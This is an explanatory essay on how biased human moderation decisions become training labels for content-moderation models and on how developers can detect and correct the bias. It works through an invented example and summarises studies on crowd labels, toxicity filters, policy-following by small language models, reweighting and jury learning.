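The size of such a gap depends on the comparison. If women are the subjects of 19% of biographies and 25% of nominations, a woman's biography is about 1.4 times as likely as a man's to face nomination:

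(0.25 / 0.19) / (0.75 / 0.81) ≈ 1.42

Part of this could reflect the age of the articles. Volunteers have organized events to write more biographies of women, and editors probably scrutinize new articles more than old ones. To isolate the effect of gender, a researcher would have to compare biographies of similar age, length and sourcing. But matching on sourcing could hide some of the bias. If journalists and historians have written less about women, equally accomplished women will have fewer sources to cite.

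Editors can also decide to keep an article that was nominated for deletion. If they keep a scientist's biography, its text stays in the training data, and the discussion provides an explicit record of approval, which is rare on Wikipedia. A developer who used nominations as labels for poor articles would still count that biography as a bad example. Using only the surviving articles would avoid this mistake, but the developer would have no record of the biographies that editors wrongly deleted or that discouraged volunteers never wrote.

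## How biases in the labels pass into a model, and what corrections achieve

If editors nominate women's biographies for deletion more often than equally good biographies of men, a model trained on the nominations can learn to do the same. If the model is then tested on other nominations by the same editors, reproducing their bias will raise its accuracy score.

### Why an ordinary test misses the bias

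Suppose two groups of users, A and B, each post 10,000 comments, and 1,000 of each group's comments break the same rule. Moderators remove 300 of group A's violations and 600 of group B's, and never remove an acceptable comment. They may have reviewed group B's comments more often, judged them more strictly, or both.

A developer who trains a model on these removals will normally test it on other comments labeled in the same way. The table compares four possible models:

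| What the model flags | Flags in group A | Flags in group B | Accuracy measured against removals | Accuracy measured against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Every violation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 94.5% | 100% |
| Violations that moderators would probably remove | 0 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Exactly what moderators removed | 300 | 600 | 100% | 94.5% |

The model that applies the rule perfectly has the lowest accuracy when the developer measures it against removals. It flags 1,100 violations that moderators left up, and each one counts as a mistake. Since 700 of these are in group A and 400 in group B, the developer might conclude that the model is biased against group A, which moderators had treated more leniently.

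The third row is more realistic than the fourth because a real model has no information about which violations moderators saw. If the model can recognize the groups from how they write, it will give group A's violations a 30% chance of removal and group B's a 60% chance. Both probabilities are correct, so comparing them with the removal rates won't reveal a problem either. But if the developer hides every comment that scores above 50%, the model will hide all of group B's violations and none of group A's, even though moderators removed group B's only twice as often.

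Demographic parity, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues define as an equal probability of a decision for each group, is a check that doesn't depend on the labels. The moderators fail it because they removed 3% of group A's comments and 6% of group B's. But failing it doesn't prove bias. If group A had broken the rule 667 times and group B 1,333 times, and moderators had removed 45% of each group's violations, they would have made the same 300 and 600 removals. To tell which explanation is right, the developer needs labels from another source.

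Careless mistakes do less damage if they affect both groups equally, because a model trained on many comments can average them out. Ye and colleagues' classifiers flagged insults that moderators had left up, and some of these may be cases where a model was more accurate than its labels.

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) looked for hidden differences by changing whose labels counted as correct. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that paid online workers had rated for toxicity. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mixture, then tested all of them on each kind of rating. The classifiers trained on one gender's ratings caught 46% to 47% of the comments that men had rated toxic and 42% to 43% of those that women had. Changing the test labels therefore shifted the result by about four percentage points,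 while switching between men's and women's training labels shifted it by about one.

The paper describes this result as more false positives on women's ratings, but the figures measure toxic comments that the classifiers missed. False positives were about equally common on men's and women's ratings. The researchers chose gender mainly because balanced samples were easier to draw by gender than by age or education, and they don't claim that men and women in general differ in this way. A subreddit could use the same method by testing a model separately on each moderator's decisions.

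### Who reports having content removed

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) asked 909 adults in the United States whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The sample deliberately included many transgender people, people of color and conservatives.

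| Group | Content taken down | Account taken down |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the researchers found that transgender people and conservatives were significantly more likely to report having content removed and losing an account. Black participants were significantly more likely than white participants to report losing an account (16% against 10%), but the difference in reported content removal was not statistically significant.

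These percentages combine how often people broke a site's rules, how often their posts were removed, and how often they objected. Someone who thought the removal of their post was fair would have answered no. To separate these factors, the researchers asked 207 people from the three groups to describe the removed content. Among transgender participants, 21% described content that seemed to follow a site's guidelines but was removed for being "adult", compared with 3% of conservatives. One transgender participant had posted a selfie with their chest taped and covered, and others had shared information about surgery. Conservatives more often described misinformation or hate speech that did break the rules. Black participants more often described posts about racism or racial justice.

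If the researchers classified the posts correctly, training on the conservatives' removals would mostly teach a model the sites' actual rules, while training on the transgender participants' removals could teach it that pictures of transgender people are pornographic. A developer who saw only the removal rates might miss this difference and treat both groups as examples of the same bias. However, the researchers had only the participants' descriptions of the posts. They also say they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they classified disputed claims about Covid-19.

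The survey is weak evidence about volunteer moderators because participants attributed 68% of content removals to the platform itself and 22.5% to users acting as moderators or administrators. Nearly half of the removals happened on Facebook, and only 7.5% on Reddit.

### What models and filters penalize

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, studied whether a community's ordinary language is labeled offensive in datasets. They trained five models to recognize comments from African American, South Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Hawaiian subreddits, on the theory that people rarely consider the common language of their own community taboo. They ran the models on texts labeled hateful, sexist or otherwise offensive in other researchers' datasets. In one dataset, 29.9% of the texts labeled offensive closely resembled comments from the African American subreddits. For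 the other four communities, the figure was between 2.2% and 5.2%.

Part of the difference could arise because Black users wrote more of the texts in the dataset, whatever their label. Language can also be common in a subreddit without moderators ever having reviewed it, which weakens the theory. But in a small user study, community members disagreed with most of the "offensive" labels and classifier decisions.

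Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that members of their own community have reclaimed. The study covered three slurs, used against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, with 100 posts for each. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

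The researchers compared each post's score from Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black. Perspective gave all of these posts a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were therefore closer to annotators' judgments of a non-Black author, which would penalize Black users who use the word among themselves. For the slur against LGBTQIA+ people, the two gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the slur against women, the scores were slightly closer to judgments of a female author.

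Annotators from the same community often disagreed. After correcting for chance, their agreement about reporting a post by a fellow member was only 0.17 to 0.20 out of 1, though such measures can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The researchers recruited annotators through groups for people who work in AI, so the sample doesn't represent the communities. Even so, the disagreement suggests that one or two members can't reliably tell developers what their whole community finds acceptable.

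Similar problems affect the filters that developers use to clean text before training language models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four of these filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two are word lists and two are classifiers, including HateBERT, a model trained on posts from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abuse. The paper also audited three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content.

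A word list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often, but the other word list, which contains slurs, flagged them slightly less often. The rates are this high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how often the filters remove such sentences from the web as a whole.

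Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, agreeing with each other 85% of the time. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, but this figure is not the filters' error rate because the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, whereas a word list only matches words.

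None of these studies traces volunteers' removals into a deployed model. Haimson and colleagues surveyed people about removals, most of them made by companies, and the other researchers tested datasets, classifiers or filters without following a moderator's decision through training. TeBlunthuis and colleagues came closer, but they measured the reverse effect, how ORES's flags influenced the decisions of Wikipedia's patrollers. It is reasonable to infer that models inherit moderators' biases, but none of these studies measured the size of the effect in a widely used product. Measuring it would require the volunteers' decisions, the model trained on them, and independent judgments of what the model later removed.

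### Facts and judgments

Developers who distrust moderators' decisions often pay people to label comments instead, but the wording of the question matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues compared two ways of asking about the same material. One group saw an invented rule and said whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and said only whether each item had certain features, such as obscene language. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting an item as a violation if a participant had found any of three prohibited features.

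People who reported facts gave answers that implied a violation more often than people who judged the rule directly, although the two methods should give the same answer. The researchers tested this with pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and with online comments, using 2,000 items in each setting and 20 answers per item from each group. On average, the share of participants whose answers implied a violation differed by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, but by less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

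Some of the difference could come from combining three answers. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of acceptable items will get at least one wrong report. But this can't explain the whole difference, because people were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features when judging a rule. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

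Models trained on the factual answers were harsher than the human judges in all four settings. For comments, training a small language model on people's judgments instead of the factual answers made it 5.5 percentage points more accurate at predicting those judgments. Switching to a larger model but still training on the factual answers improved accuracy by only 2.1 points.

A good argument for using moderators' decisions instead of some crowd labels is that moderators decide whether to remove a comment, which is also what a moderation model will have to do. They usually know the rule and the consequences for the author. A crowd worker who rates a comment as "toxic" hasn't decided that it should be removed. In Barnoy's survey of AOL users, people often called a comment toxic and still wanted to keep it.

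The argument applies only to decisions that a person made. AutoModerator works much like the researchers' factual method: it looks for a feature and then applies a rule. A comment that nobody reviewed doesn't reflect a judgment. Human moderators also judge by their own community's rules, so their decisions may not suit a developer with different rules. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments under carefully managed conditions instead of copying past decisions and their biases. The experiment used online workers and invented rules, and the difference was smallest for clothing and comments, so it doesn't show how much moderators' decisions would improve a real filter.

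### Whether a new written policy is enough

A developer who discovers a bias might try to fix it by giving the model a new policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested how well this works with two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers, who work at eBay, first asked each model to remove or allow 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset and 500 medical claims without giving it a policy. They then gave it a stricter or more permissive policy and measured

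override success rate = decisions that changed / decisions that could have changed

The denominator was the number of items the model had originally allowed if the policy was stricter, or had originally removed if the policy was more permissive.

With only a written policy, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 80.0%. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples labeled under the new policy, which lowered the rate in six of eight comparisons. They conclude that the effects of earlier training can persist despite both methods.

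However, the measure exaggerates resistance because it includes items for which the model's original decision is also correct under the new policy. The strict hate-speech policy still allows posts that are neither hateful nor offensive. A model that continues to allow such a post is following the policy, but the measure counts this as a failure.

The paper reports enough detail to correct for this in one case. Llama had originally allowed 127 of the hate-speech dataset's posts, and 99 of them were neither hateful nor offensive according to the dataset. The results under the strict policy were:

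| Method | Decisions that changed | Decisions that match the new policy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 61 of 127 (48%) | 86 of 127 (68%) |
| Fine-tuning | 27 of 127 (21%) | 116 of 127 (91%) |

Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model follow the strict policy better on these posts, even though the model scored worse on the published measure. Fine-tuning changed fewer decisions mainly because it stopped the model from removing harmless posts.

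In some cases, the models did fail to follow the policy they were given. A strict medical policy required them to remove false and partly false claims, but Llama switched to removing only 17% of the false claims and 16% of the partly false claims it had originally allowed. Mistral switched on 83% and 64% of those it had originally allowed. Under the permissive hate-speech policy, Llama also continued to remove a third of the merely offensive posts it had removed before, although the policy allowed them.

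Today's leading models are far more capable than those in the study and would probably follow a written policy more closely. The study also did not involve models trained on volunteers' decisions. But a developer still can't assume that a new policy has replaced what a model learned from old labels. To check, the developer can test the model on items where the policy and the old labels disagree, because a model that ignored the policy would still do well on the others.

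### Weighting by the chance of review

If moderators review some kinds of comments more often than others, a developer with access to the moderation log can train only on reviewed comments and give each one the weight

weight = 1 / P(reviewed | recorded features of the comment)

A reviewed comment that had a 10% chance of review counts as ten comments, to represent similar ones that nobody reviewed. The developer estimates this chance by comparing reviewed and unreviewed comments on features such as the text, the number of reports and the time of day.

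Whether this corrects the bias in the invented example depends on where the bias came from:

| What moderators did | Removals in A and B | Weights in A and B | Weighted removals in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed 30% of A's violations and 60% of B's, and removed all they reviewed | 300 and 600 | 3.33 and 1.67 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Reviewed 60% of both groups' violations, but removed only half of the ones they reviewed in A | 300 and 600 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 500 and 1,000 |

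Weighting removes the bias completely in the first case and leaves the two-to-one gap in the second, because it can correct for which comments moderators saw but not for how they judged them.

Like any training on reviewed comments alone, the method assumes that data are missing at random and that every kind of comment has some chance of review. If readers report a user because of an old feud that the log doesn't show, the weights will be wrong. Rarely reviewed comments are also a problem, because one with a 0.1% chance of review counts as 1,000 comments. A single careless approval of such a comment has as much influence as 500 approvals of comments with a 50% chance. Developers can cap the weights to prevent this, but the cap brings back some of the original bias.

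### Modeling individual labelers

Most classifiers learn a single answer for each comment, which hides disagreement between labelers. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called jury learning. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, the model learns to predict how each labeler would judge a comment, using the labeler's identity and demographic information. Its users then choose whose predicted opinions should count.

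Suppose a subreddit's log contains decisions by ten moderators. Eight would remove a post containing a reclaimed slur, and two, who belong to the group the slur targets, would keep it. An ordinary model would learn that the post is probably unacceptable. With jury learning, the subreddit could choose a jury in which half the members resemble those two. The jury would then split evenly, showing that the decision depends on who makes it.

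Like Venire's model, this one can learn from ordinary moderation logs. Reddit's logs record moderators' usernames but not their race or gender. The omission may not matter much, since Koshy and colleagues report that demographic information added little to jury learning's accuracy in a test on toxicity.

Jury learning assumes that each labeler made enough decisions for a model to learn their habits, and that the labelers reviewed comparable comments. If one moderator works at night, when most of the spam arrives, the model may treat the difference in comments as a difference in strictness. Jury learning also can't supply an opinion that no labeler holds. If all ten moderators are biased against group B, every possible jury will be too. Even if the data includes the right people, somebody has to choose the jury. Chance and colleagues' results suggest that choosing jurors by identity won't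 settle what a community thinks, because its members disagree.

### Dropping information about the author

A simpler correction is to train the model without usernames, account ages, karma and other information about authors. The model then can't directly penalize a comment for having a new or unpopular author. This works if the bias can reach the model only through that information.

Often it isn't, because the text contains clues about who wrote it. Suppose 40% of group B's violations and 5% of group A's contain a certain harmless phrase. If a violation contains the phrase, there is an 89% chance that it came from group B. A model that sees only the text would therefore estimate the probability of removal as

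0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 30% ≈ 57%

For violations without the phrase, the same calculation gives about 42%. The two groups' average scores are now close, at about 48% for group B and 42% for group A. But if the developer hides everything that scores above 50%, this will hide 400 of group B's violations and only 50 of group A's. The original gap of two to one becomes eight to one, even though the model has no information about authors except what they wrote.

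Dropping author information can still reduce bias. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia, a model without it flagged anonymous editors less disproportionately but was also less accurate. Author information could also help an author, however. Chance and colleagues' annotators often judged a post differently depending on whether they imagined its author as a member of the group or an outsider. A model without information about the author can't make that distinction. To provide it, a platform would have to collect or guess its users' race and sexuality, and many users would reasonably object.

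### Relabeling a random sample

To find out whether these corrections worked, a developer needs labels that don't depend on the original decisions. The most direct way to get them is to draw a random sample of all posted comments, including those that moderators removed or never reviewed. Several people then judge each comment without seeing who wrote it or what happened to it. Following Balagopalan and colleagues, the developer should show these judges the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. The judges also need to see the surrounding thread.

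In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 comments from each group would contain about 100 violations per group. Moderators would have removed about 30 of group A's violations and 60 of group B's. The estimated difference of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is small enough to show that moderators treated the groups differently but too large to show exactly by how much. If only 1% of comments broke the rule, the same precision would require 10,000 comments from each group. The developer could review fewer comments by sampling suspicious ones more heavily, as long as they recorded each comment's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

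The developer can use the same sample to test the model. A model that flags every violation would now get full credit, and one that copies the moderators would lose points for missing roughly 70 violations in group A and 40 in group B. But a few thousand new labels may be too few to train a replacement, so the old labels often remain in the training data.

This method depends on the new judgments being a better standard than the old ones. In the two audits that Koshy and colleagues cite, moderators who rejudged old comments disagreed with the original outcomes more than a quarter of the time. But the original moderators may have been right, since they could look up a user's history. If the new judges share the original moderators' prejudice against a dialect, hiding the author's name won't help, because they can still recognize the dialect. The developer can check for this prejudice by recruiting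 some judges who speak the dialect and some who don't, then comparing their answers, as Binns and colleagues did with men and women. If the two sets of judges disagree, the developer still has to decide whose standard the model should follow.
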